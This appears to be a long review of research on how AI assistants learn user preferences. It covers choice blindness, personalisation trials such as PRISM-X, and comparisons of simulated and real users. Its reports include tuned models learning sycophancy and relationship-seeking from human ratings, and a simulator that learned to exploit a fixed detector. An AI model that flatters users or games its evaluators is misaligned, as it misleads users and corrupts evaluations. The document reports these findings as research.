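If people can sincerely justify a choice they did not make, their explanations are poor evidence of why they made the choices they did. When an assistant asks "Why did you pick this flight?", the user might give a plausible reason they have just thought of, which the assistant could then apply to every later booking.

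In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that many participants notice the swap but keep quiet. They ran the task on a computer with 64 people, swapped eight of each person's choices, and afterwards asked participants to identify the swapped pairs.

| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps identified afterwards | 84% | 43% |
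| Unreported swaps identified afterwards | 83% | 29% |

Grassi and colleagues estimate that, across both experiments, people noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they did not report. Participants' pupils also widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, even when they said nothing. Some assumed they had pressed the wrong key. Of the ten people in the first experiment who never reported a swap, nine thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for them.

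The evidence for faces is much weaker, since participants failed to identify most of the unreported swaps even afterwards. They may never have noticed them, or they may have noticed and then forgotten, because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. A computer that makes eight odd mistakes also arouses more suspicion than a single card trick. Choice blindness therefore seems real in some conditions but less common than the early results suggested. People reported more swaps when they had felt confident of their choice and, for faces, when the two differed clearly in attractiveness.

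A user's silence is not good evidence of approval. Suppose an assistant books the 9:40 flight when the user picked the 9:10. The user may not notice, or may notice and assume they clicked on the wrong line. In either case, if the assistant records the 9:40 as accepted, it will learn from its own mistake. Asking the user to explain the booking may not help, because they may come up with a reason for a choice they didn't make.

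### Whether choosing changes liking

Some psychologists argue that choosing something makes people like it more. Taya, Gupta and colleagues note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) that people can show an increased preference within seconds for an option swapped in for the one they chose. In older experiments, participants rated some items, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated everything again. Their ratings rose for the chosen item and fell for the rejected one.

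That design is flawed because ratings are imprecise. Someone who gives two snacks the same score may already like one slightly more. They will tend to choose that one and rate it higher the second time, even if their taste has not changed.

Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, argue that later experiments have avoided this problem and still found the effect. They propose a model in which a person has an ideal level $p_j$ of each feature and values an option $x$ by how close it comes:

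$$a(x) = -\gamma\sqrt{\sum_j w_j (x_j - p_j)^2}$$

Here $w_j$ is the attention paid to feature $j$, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly closeness affects the choice. A softmax rule turns these values into choice probabilities. After each choice, the ideal levels and attention weights shift so that the same choice becomes more likely next time. In a simulation, a chooser that began with no preference between two kinds of option came to strongly prefer one because of its first few random choices.

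Hornsby and Love tested the idea on 953 Americans, who voted for one of two fictional politicians on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. Each candidate then announced a randomly assigned position on abortion, immigration or trade. On a scale where 100 meant full agreement with the right-wing position, the median score was 56 among participants whose candidate had taken that position and 39 among those whose candidate had taken the left-wing one. The effect was large among Republicans (82 versus 50) and not statistically significant among Democrats.

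The participants' views on abortion may not have changed that much. They were asked how far they agreed with "your candidate's newly revealed opinion", wording that encourages loyalty, and their answers had no consequences. Hornsby and Love also cite a study of 283,000 British shoppers, who became more likely to repeat a purchase the more often they had made it. But the shoppers had also tried the products, so they may have learned that the products were good rather than come to like them because they had chosen them. These two explanations are also hard to separate when an assistant's users are still learning their own tastes.

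Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, removed that difficulty by controlling the first choice. Participants chose between a target lottery and another that was obviously better or worse, for example because its top prize was 20 pence higher or lower. The alternative they saw was picked at random, so chance determined whether people who simply wanted more money took the target, and the choice taught them nothing about their tastes. They then chose between the target and a third lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Each person did this for eight targets, and one of their 16 choices determined their bonus.

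The analysis covered 586 people who never took an obviously worse lottery. Those who had taken the targets earlier chose them 6.05 times out of eight on average, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them and 6.06 for a separate group that had never seen them. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect.

This is better evidence than the political experiment because the choices had consequences and the first ones were assigned at random. However, Alós-Ferrer and Granic did not test first choices that involve a trade-off, and the main psychological theory of the effect says that trade-offs cause it. According to that theory, giving something up makes people uncomfortable, and they reduce the discomfort by deciding they never much wanted what they gave up. A traveller who accepts a layover to save $80 makes such a trade-off.

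If lotteries are typical, an assistant can treat past bookings as evidence of tastes that the bookings did not change. But an assistant's early guesses matter more if trade-offs change tastes. For example, it might suggest JetBlue for no good reason, and the user might like JetBlue a little more after accepting. The assistant's predictions would then become more accurate partly because it had helped create the preference it was predicting. Held-out accuracy would not reveal this.

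### Helping users form a preference

An assistant that can't find a preference could help the user develop one. *Beyond expert users* turns this proposal into a model called CoPref, which sorts the features of a product by what a particular user needs before they can have an opinion:

- **Search features**, such as price, need only a question.
- **Experience features** need examples, because the user recognises what they like when they see it.
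- **Credence features** need an explanation. Someone who has never heard of lyocell can't say whether they prefer it to viscose.

The researchers tried this on 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. Afterwards, they stated a preference in 85% of cases where they had seen examples and 75% where they had read an explanation. But any written answer counted as a preference, and the choice blindness experiments show that people can produce an answer when asked. The researchers did not check whether these preferences predicted which sweater a person would buy.

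They also built a benchmark, CoShop, in which simulated users shop for clothes, films and books. An agent has up to five exchanges with the user and then recommends five items, and the user picks one. The agent succeeds only if the user picks the right item, so it has to find that item and teach the user enough to recognise it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but only 28% of the time when users had to form their preferences during the conversation. With those users, none of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any of the three catalogues.

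The models asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but they did not explain technical features unprompted. Giving two of the smaller models the user's past ratings or purchases did not significantly improve their performance, but replacing the models' item descriptions with complete ones raised GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate from 36% to 46%. For users like these, past choices were less useful than fuller item descriptions. A flight assistant could, for example, tell a traveller that a cheap itinerary requires them to collect and re-check their bags, then ask whether they mind.

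CoPref's users form their preferences only in a restricted sense. Each has a target item from the start, the conversation only reveals which of its features they want, and they keep each preference once they have it. This gives the researchers a right answer to score against. But Slovic's work raises the possibility, which this design leaves out, that the assistant's choice of examples influences what the user wants. A real traveller might end up wanting legroom if the assistant's first example had plenty of it, or a low fare if the first example was cheap. Experimenters would then have no fixed target for judging whether the assistant had helped.

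## Simulated users compared with people

Simulated users like CoShop's shoppers are now a standard way to test whether an assistant learns preferences. According to *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), most research on personalising language models replaces people with invented personas, simulated users, artificial conversations or language models that act as judges. Whether the findings apply to people depends on how closely these substitutes resemble real users. Three experiments published in 2026 compared such substitutes directly with people.

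### Why researchers simulate users, and how

Studies with people are expensive and slow. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) paid 530 participants £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in total. Testing another assistant would mean paying participants again, whereas a simulated user can repeat a task with a hundred versions of an assistant without fatigue. If the researchers invented the simulated user's preferences, they also know which answer is right.

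*AcCoRD* builds a simulated user by giving a language model a scenario, a list of preferences and rules for revealing them. In one scenario, the user needs a flight from New York to San Francisco on 15 December and a hotel for five nights. It wants a direct flight and an upgrade to business class for under $150, but will settle for $200. It refuses to fly with United, Alaska or American, but may reveal this only if the agent mentions the relevant information. Exactly one flight in the agent's search results satisfies every preference. The researchers also add decoys that satisfy every preference except the fallback, such as the $200 limit, so that an agent can't find the right flight by luck.

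Researchers can also have a simulated user imitate a real person by describing that person's background and tastes in its instructions, then check its judgements against the person's own. This is a harder test because a real person's preferences were not written to be easy to act out.

### Four models, two years later

Kirk and colleagues' experiment builds on PRISM, a dataset from 2023 in which 1,500 people described how AI systems should behave, chatted with language models and rated the replies. About two years later, 530 of them returned to compare four models based on Meta's Llama:

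- the original model
- a model tuned on ratings pooled from many PRISM participants
- a model tuned on the same ratings, with a separate adjustment for each person
- a model whose prompt described the participant, using either demographic details alone or also a summary that GPT-4o had written from their earlier answers and conversations

Both kinds of tuning learn from pairs of replies to a message $x$, where person $u$ preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$. For individual tuning, the main part of the training increases

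$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x, u)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x, u)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the tuned one and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the logarithm of the softmax choice rule for two options. The reward of a reply is the logarithm of how much more likely the tuned model is to write it than the original was. Pooled tuning leaves out $u$. In individual tuning, $u$ stands for ten learned tokens that the system places before the person's message. Each person's tokens are a different mixture of the same components, so people with similar tastes can share what the model has learned.

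Participants did not know which model was which. They held conversations on four topics: anything they liked, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they sent one opening message to all four models, picked the best reply, chatted with each model, and then ranked and rated all four. They also named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, though they did not actually pay. The last two columns show differences from the original model.

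| Model | Picked after first reply | Rating out of 100 | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted with a description | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Tuning clearly helped, but most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like. Individual tuning added only about 1.5 points to the rating. That gain was statistically significant, but the two tuned models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences. The pooled model may also have adapted to individuals indirectly, by learning which replies suit people who raise certain topics.

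The poor result for prompting is harder to interpret. The models were small, the prompts were not optimised, and the prompted models wrote the shortest replies. Their first replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 355 for the tuned models, and participants tended to choose longer replies. After an adjustment for length, prompting no longer did significantly worse than the original model in choices and rankings, although its ratings remained slightly lower. The adjustment also removed most of the pooled model's advantage in first replies. A stronger model with good notes about its user might do much better.

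Participants also judged which reply felt most personalised. They picked their favourite reply in 79% of trials, and they chose the prompted model less often than the original model, which had no information about them. A user's sense that a reply is personalised is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has learned anything about them.

The participants' stated preferences had changed little. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, yet 92% agreed that their 2023 description still reflected what they wanted. Rereading their own words may have encouraged them to agree, but only 47% edited the description when invited to.

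### What people reward and what they accept

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the conversations for several traits from 1 to 10. The tuned models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy, which includes flattery and excessive agreement, and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, such as claiming shared experiences. They also scored 0.46 points higher for specificity.

People's ratings were 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy, 4.9 points higher for each point of specificity and 1.1 points higher for each point of relationship-seeking, with length and the other traits held constant. An assistant that learns from approval will therefore tend to learn flattery along with usefulness. A user may enjoy agreement in a five-minute chat but not want it from an assistant that helps with important decisions. The experiment did not follow participants long enough to measure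 any harm.

Participants also rated how acceptable they found six ways of personalising an AI system, averaged over usefulness, comfort and a sense of control:

| What the system learns from | Acceptability out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 76 |
| The user's ratings of replies | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | 50 |
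| Facial expressions or eye movements | 36 |

The top two methods, which rely on explicit input, averaged 74.2, while passive inference averaged 52.5. The passive average is a poor guide to how people feel about an assistant that learns from corrections, because it includes watching them through a camera. Chat history is the closest match to such an assistant, and participants rated it 71 for usefulness but only 58 for control. Notes that users can read and correct might partly address the concern about control.

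### GPT-4o in the participants' place

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, playing each participant. Its instructions contained the person's demographic details and their descriptions of how AI should behave and of their own values. In one version, GPT-4o read the person's four conversations and ranked the models as that person would. In the other, it received only the topic, held its own conversations and ranked the models.

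The table compares the results with how consistent each person's ranking was with their own ratings from the same trial. The last column is calculated from the reported rank correlations.

| Source of the ranking | Named the person's favourite | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, from its own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, from the person's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
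| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | about 79% |

GPT-4o beat random guessing, but that is an easy standard. Judging by the individually tuned model's estimated odds, participants ranked it first in about a third of trials, so naming that model every time would have worked about as well as asking GPT-4o to hold its own conversations. On the other hand, people gave their ratings and rankings in one sitting, so a person asked again a month later might well match their first answer less than 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage when it held its own conversations, because it judged different replies from the ones the person had read.

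The overall results were much closer. Estimates of each model's popularity from simulated rankings had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with estimates from people's rankings, though a high correlation is fairly easy to get with only four models. When GPT-4o read the people's conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the individually tuned one. A researcher relying on those rankings would have concluded that individual tuning was slightly harmful.

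One reason for the contrast is that GPT-4o strongly favoured whatever it read first. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model in its list best in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%. People chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order, so the bias largely cancelled out in the averages, but it still spoiled many individual predictions.

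GPT-4o also conversed differently. GPT-5.4 scored the users' messages on the same kind of scale as the models' replies:

| Trait of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Sycophancy | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Repeating details of the profile | 1.4 | 3.6 |

The last two rows matter most for learning unstated preferences. A simulated user that recites its profile leaves the assistant with less to infer, as do the simulated users in Mehri and colleagues' benchmark, who say exactly what is wrong. The simulated users in the table were also much more alike than real users. They favoured general policy debates such as universal basic income, while people raised abortion, immigration and recent news.

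The models also behaved differently with simulated users. In conversations with people, more flattery from either side predicted more from the other in the next turn, so flattery escalated. But when a simulated user became more flattering, the model became slightly less so. A developer who tested only with simulated users could miss this escalation.

Kirk and colleagues describe their simulator as a common but fairly naive design, so newer simulators could score better.

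### Learning from edits, with and without people

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) made the same comparison for simplified versions of the methods that learn from a user's edits. GPT-4o summarised Wikipedia articles, and a user revised each summary for an assigned audience. One version of the assistant learned nothing, another saw the user's last five edits, and a third kept a running list of inferred preferences. Gröner and Chiou measured how similar each draft was to the user's final text.

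GPT-4o first played both the assistant and the user, with 20 articles and four audiences. After a single edit, both learning methods beat the assistant that did not learn, but they then stopped improving. Learning had no clear benefit when the audience was managers and CEOs, apparently because GPT-4o's ordinary summaries already suited managers by the standard it applied as the user.

That result points to a weakness in the simulation. GPT-4o wrote the drafts, inferred the preferences and played the user, so the assistant only had to recover a style that GPT-4o would produce. The simulated user's edits were also unusually consistent. When Gröner and Chiou let it edit without first asking it whether a summary needed changes, it rewrote summaries that were already suitable.

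People then did a shorter version with ten articles and two audiences, busy managers and children watching television. The drafts improved significantly from first to last only for the assistant with the running list. Gröner and Chiou doubt even that improvement, because everyone in that group seemed to have cut sentences with little or no rephrasing. This assistant was also slower to load, which may have driven away the more careful participants. People may also make fewer changes because they are tired, and this measure would count that as the assistant learning their taste.

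People's edits gave the assistant less to learn from. Their summaries for children averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for GPT-4o's. After one participant cut a summary heavily, the assistant noted a "preference for brevity" and the removal of details such as release dates. It did not record how long the summary should be or why the participant had removed the details. The frequent cutting also supports Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' worry that a draft anchors the person who edits it. Their own evidence for this came from a language model.

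Gröner and Chiou's data can't establish their conclusion that the learning methods did not benefit people. Of the 76 people they recruited, 64 finished. They excluded 18 for taking less than five minutes and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. That left 30 people in groups of 9, 13 and 8, too few to detect a moderate benefit reliably. Putting the 16 back did not change which group improved significantly, but it added mostly unedited summaries.

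The tests also differed. Gröner and Chiou compared the learning methods with no learning when they used simulated users, but with people they tested whether each group's drafts improved over time. The participants were guessing what children or managers would like, so the experiment did not measure how well an assistant learns someone's own style. The safest conclusion is that the benefit appeared immediately with simulated users but did not appear dependably with people.

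### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents. In each of its 165 tasks, a customer contacts an airline or an online shop, for example to change a booking or return an air purifier. A language model normally plays the customer, but Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the same customers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent, and collected three conversations for each task.

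They also tested 31 simulators, including models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families and four models trained specially to imitate people. An index from 0 to 100 averages six kinds of similarity to the human participants. Four concern behaviour: style, how users give information, how they deal with uncertainty, and how they react to errors. The other two compare how often the agent succeeds and how users rate it. For a behaviour that occurs at rate $M$ in the simulator and $H$ in people, the similarity is

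$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, a similarity of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 29.0% of people's, a similarity of only 7.

| User | Index |
|---|---|
| People compared with other people | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 |
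| GPT-4o | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.0 |
| UserLM-8B (trained to imitate users) | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59.2 |

More capable models were not reliably better simulators, as the two Claude scores show. Small differences in rank mean little, because the index gives equal weight to very different things and its style score includes how often users type a dash. But the gap between the best simulator and people is too large to dismiss for that reason.

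The agent also appeared to work better with most of the general-purpose models simulating users than with people. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people but in up to 77.8% with simulators. When the agent asked one customer for a name, ZIP code and order number, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) likewise found that simulated users are wordier and more easily satisfied than real ones, which can make chatbots look better than they are.

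By contrast, the agent succeeded less often with the specially trained simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following the instructions for the role.

Simulators also rated the agent more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1 rated its resemblance to a human 55% of the scale higher, and its overall performance 18% higher. The benchmark's own answers were also in doubt, because people judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures. Some of these people may have missed an error in the booking, but the check requires one exact final state of the company's database, so it can also fail an agent that solved the problem in another valid way. A large part of the appeal of simulated users is that the right answer is known, which helps only if real users would accept that answer.

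These customers were also role-playing, and their tasks centred on explicit requests, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about unstated preferences. But a user who volunteers information makes both explicit requests and unstated preferences easier to handle, so results from tests of preference learning are probably inflated too.

### More realistic simulators

Telling a simulator to act more like a person is not enough. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The model became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, about twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

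Training simulators has worked better. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) first trained a small Llama model on messages that real users had sent to chatbots. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for covering its assigned task and for being classified as a real user by a detector of simulated users. When the detector was fixed, the simulator soon learned to exploit it by writing longer messages over fewer turns, so they retrained the detector every 25 steps.

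UserLM-2.0, a small model trained to simulate users, passed a test of naturalness in 71.8% of conversations, compared with 10.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acting on instructions alone. The test was lenient, since a conversation passed if it fooled any one of three detectors. Only 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were both natural and faithful to the task. *MIMESIS* (2026) presents another small trained simulator, which scored 94.0 on a measure of behavioural fidelity, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5.

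A simulated user that sounds realistic may not match a particular person's tastes. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested this match with researchers who had received personalised reports on scientific papers. Four language models used information about each researcher to predict which parts that person had liked, and they did no better than always giving the more common answer.

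The strongest evidence for simulating individuals comes from "digital twins", which draw on far more information than the profiles GPT-4o received. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins that used interviews and surveys reproduced people's answers to other survey questions 86% as well as the people reproduced their own. Twins with more than 500 answers per person reached about 88% on a similar measure.

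Such percentages can be misleading because many people give the same answers. GPT-4o reached 58% of people's own consistency when it read their conversations, but random guessing would have reached 36%. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, an agent that knew nothing about a participant matched 65% of their choices. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern in personality questionnaires, where models with a low average error often gave answers close to those of people in general.

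### Comparing methods and predicting people

A simulator can reproduce a group's overall preferences without using any information about individuals. If 60 of 100 travellers prefer booking assistant A and 40 prefer B, a simulator that randomly assigns a preference for A to 60 travellers and B to the rest reproduces the overall split exactly. On average, however, it matches individual travellers' preferences only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$).

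The overall result may be enough for a developer choosing which assistant to release to everyone, but it is less useful for deciding which assistant suits one traveller. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) calculated separate rankings of language models for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' replies. For 57% of them, the personal ranking had almost no correlation with the overall one. Some of the difference is probably noise, since each personal ranking relied on one person's votes and another method of calculation showed less divergence.

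Simulated users are therefore most useful for comparing methods that differ substantially. Kirk and colleagues' simulators correctly placed both tuned models above the original, but one version reversed the order of the tuned models, which differed only slightly. The experiment on edits suggests that even large differences need some checking with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

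A researcher with ten ways of learning travel preferences could use this approach to discard the weakest eight. The researcher would still have to ask a traveller to judge the flights picked by the remaining two to find out whether either had learned what that traveller likes.

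## Whether laboratory findings hold in everyday use

Testing with people instead of simulated users removes one source of doubt, but the people still know they are in an experiment. FLIGHTPREF's players booked imaginary flights for half an hour, earned 20 cents for each correct booking, lost 80 cents for each wrong one, and never used the assistant again. Someone who books real trips with an assistant for years may behave quite differently.

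### Internal and ecological validity

An experiment has internal validity if what the researchers varied caused the differences they measured. Qiu and colleagues trained the same models on transcripts that differed in who made the recommendations, so the recommendations almost certainly caused the gap between Bayesian and oracle teaching. A study can have ecological validity without internal validity. If a company adds memory to its booking assistant in December and satisfaction rises, the users and trips are real, but the holidays may have caused the rise.

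Critics often dismiss an experiment as lacking ecological validity without explaining what it should have resembled. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) argue in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* that researchers should name the particular setting they want to draw conclusions about. They cite the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who thought a laboratory room was well suited to studying how children react to a strange place, but not how they behave at home. By the same reasoning, a half-hour laboratory session with an unfamiliar assistant resembles a user's first day with a new assistant much more than their fifth year with it.

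### How experiments differ from everyday use

| | Typical experiment | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the task | The researchers | The user |
| Cost of a wrong booking | Nothing, or under a dollar | A change fee or a spoiled trip |
| Features that matter | Four to eight, all listed | Dozens, many of them unlisted |
| Length of the relationship | Minutes or days | Months or years |
| Who is watching | Researchers and the assistant | The assistant and the company behind it |

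Researchers who choose the tasks can make sure that every feature varies. In everyday use, a user may take thirty flights to the same office and one honeymoon, which gives the assistant plenty of evidence of what they prefer on work trips but almost none of what they want on a honeymoon.

The cost of errors affects how much evidence the assistant gets. A FLIGHTPREF user who lost 80 cents through a wrong booking kept playing and described the right flight. A traveller who loses $200 may explain more carefully, or may go back to booking their own flights, and then the assistant learns nothing more.

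An assistant needs more choices to learn preferences over more features, because each choice carries limited information. Qiu and colleagues' task had 624 possible users, but five choices among three flights can produce only $3^5 = 243$ different records, too few to tell all the users apart. FLIGHTPREF's eight features allow $5^8$, or about 390,000, sets of weights, and separating them takes at least 12 such choices. With 20 features it takes at least 30, more than seven years of bookings for someone who flies four times a year. Real booking pages list more than three flights, so each choice can reveal more. The assistant also doesn't need to learn every weight, and it can start from what most travellers like. Even so, accuracy after five rounds with four features is a poor guide to how quickly an assistant would learn a real traveller's tastes.

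*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled trials of chatbots that lasted only three to twelve weeks, though longer experiments exist. People drop out of such trials because they have to turn up on schedule. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that participants who know researchers are logging their conversations may talk differently.

This last problem also arises outside laboratories. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an online experiment in which people behaved differently depending on what they had read about how a recommendation algorithm worked and whether it would personalise their recommendations. In a survey afterwards, participants said they also changed their behaviour on the platforms they normally use, sometimes to help the algorithm and sometimes to hide things from it. Everyday users are therefore self-conscious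 too, but they are thinking about what the assistant will suggest next, while a study participant may also be wondering how a researcher will judge them.

### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed people over repeated sessions with personalised models. On five consecutive days, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes discussing relationships with a language model. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

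- a model that knew nothing about them
- a model with a summary of their earlier conversations
- a model with a summary of a survey they had filled in about their life, interests and personality

Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the analysis covers 992.

Ratings of the model's competence, its usefulness and how close people felt to it rose by about 0.15 points per session in all three groups. Personalisation made no significant difference to any of these ratings, although participants could clearly tell when a model was using information about them. Without the first group for comparison, it would have been easy to attribute the improvement to memory rather than repeated use.

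Mehri and colleagues' 19 participants, by contrast, grew less satisfied when the assistant had no memory. The tasks probably explain the difference, because these participants had to repeat the same preferences in every session, while the relationship topics changed daily and left little to repeat. In everyday use, how valuable memory seems may depend heavily on how often users would otherwise have to repeat themselves.

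Some effects differed between groups, though Akbulut and colleagues treat most of them as exploratory. After the first session, people with either personalised model reported being less inclined to take its advice than people with the unpersonalised model (by 0.34 and 0.39 points). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model can seem intrusive if it appears to know someone too soon. This can't explain the result for the memory group, because that model had nothing to remember on the first day. They also note that its instructions differed from the unpersonalised model's from the start, which seems the likelier cause.

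People also put more personal details into their messages as the days went by. The increase was faster with the memory model, although people using it did not report sharing more than the other groups did. The overall difference between the memory group and the unpersonalised group (an average count of 3.34 against 3.04) narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, an assistant with a memory gradually receives more evidence about its user, which would not show up in a single session.

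Akbulut and colleagues caution that they assigned each day's topic and instructed the model to keep to it, whereas people choosing for themselves would steer the conversation more freely and vary how much they engaged. A more serious limitation for preference learning is that the models used only what people had told them and were not instructed to infer anything more. The trial is therefore good evidence about how people react when an assistant remembers what they said, but it does not test whether an assistant can infer preferences they have not stated.

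### Suggestions that users ignore

A proactive assistant offers help before the user asks, so it has to learn when to stay quiet. In another 2026 study, researchers had GPT-4.1 simulate 1,000 fictional people going through a week of activities and reacting to an assistant's suggestions. A small Llama model was trained on about 100,000 of these reactions to learn what people generally want. It then adapted to each user in five ways, including timing, tone and how much initiative to take.

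The adaptation works by changing the model's internal activity instead of retraining it. For each respect $k$, the system averages the activity produced by descriptions of what the user wanted, and subtracts the average for suggestions the user turned down or ignored. The result is a direction $v_k$, which the system adds to the activity $h$ when the model writes its next suggestion:

$$h' = h + \sum_k \alpha_k v_k$$

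The strength $\alpha_k$ grows with repeated complaints and fades when no recent feedback supports it.

The researchers tested the assistant with 34 people. Each first compared ten pairs of suggestions in illustrated everyday scenes, and participants preferred the personalised suggestion 62% of the time. The assistant had personalised those suggestions for invented people, so this figure does not measure whether the assistant had learned the participants' own tastes.

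The second part of the study came closer to everyday use. Each participant rated ten more suggestions from one of three assistants, which adapted after every rating, after every other rating, or never. The assistant that adapted every time had higher average ratings than the one that never adapted for trust, satisfaction and three other qualities, and the one that adapted every other time generally fell in between. Each group had about eleven people, so the researchers treat these results as descriptive.

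They also found ignored suggestions hard to interpret, because silence can have causes other than dislike. Their system still counts silence as evidence against the suggestion. The strength of that evidence depends on what the user was doing. Suppose a user is equally likely to want or not want reminders at breakfast, and ignores unwanted ones 90% of the time. If the user is busy cooking and would ignore even a wanted reminder 80% of the time, silence raises the probability that reminders are unwanted from 50% to only 53%. If the user is looking at their phone and would ignore a wanted reminder 20% of the time, silence raises it to 82%.

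An experiment with illustrated scenes can't provide these percentages, because a participant reading about someone cooking has both hands free and has agreed to respond. A real assistant could use sensors to learn more about the situation, but users would have to accept being watched, and PRISM-X participants found facial expressions and eye movements the least acceptable source of personalisation.

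### Questions about tasks that people chose

In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave users much more control over the task. Their system, DITTO, uses a language model to build a small working app on request, such as a meal planner. It adds prompts to the app, such as questions, alternative layouts and deliberately unfinished parts, to help users notice what they would like to change.

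Twelve people used DITTO for three sessions each, on learning, writing and planning tasks whose subjects they chose. They acted on 42% of the 330 prompts, but rated the ones they left alone about as welcome (3.97 out of 5) as the ones they acted on (3.98). Some were glad to see an alternative because it confirmed that they preferred what they had. An assistant that learned only from clicks would have counted most of the prompts as unwanted.

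Participants repeated their interface choices across sessions no more often than chance. This is weak evidence that their tastes were inconsistent, because only six pairs of choices in the study were comparable. Each task produced a different app, so people almost never faced the same decision twice. Laboratory tasks usually hide this difficulty by offering the same features in every round.

Three of the twelve participants then used DITTO only on their own tasks, for six or seven sessions each over three to four days. The tasks included a study guide to the four Gospels, a worst-case projection for the bond market and a pastry course. Kim and colleagues used the first three sessions to predict whether each person would act on later prompts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower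 is better.

| Participant | Prediction from own history | Prediction from everyone's history |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. Predictions from a person's own history were no better than that for two of the three people, and for the third they barely improved on predictions from the pooled history.

Participants' feelings about being asked were easier to predict. Participant A's history correctly indicated that she would be glad of every later prompt she rated. Participant B's own history correctly indicated mild annoyance, while the pooled history wrongly indicated that he would be slightly pleased. Several of each person's preferences about how to be asked had settled by the second session. Two participants' preferences for how finished an app should look when it asked for input kept changing, apparently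 because they depended on the task.

These are case studies of three people, all returning volunteers. From the fourth session on, DITTO used each person's profile to choose which prompts to show, so the later reactions partly reflect what the system had already inferred about them.

### What months of use add

Dates become important when an assistant works for someone over months, because without them, behaviour repeated in one session looks the same in the record as behaviour that recurs over time. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who shows signs of distress ten times, which may be curiosity if it happens in one conversation but may indicate a growing problem if it happens over ten weekly conversations. A traveller who rejects three early flights in one afternoon may have a breakfast meeting, while one who rejects them on three separate trips probably dislikes early flights.

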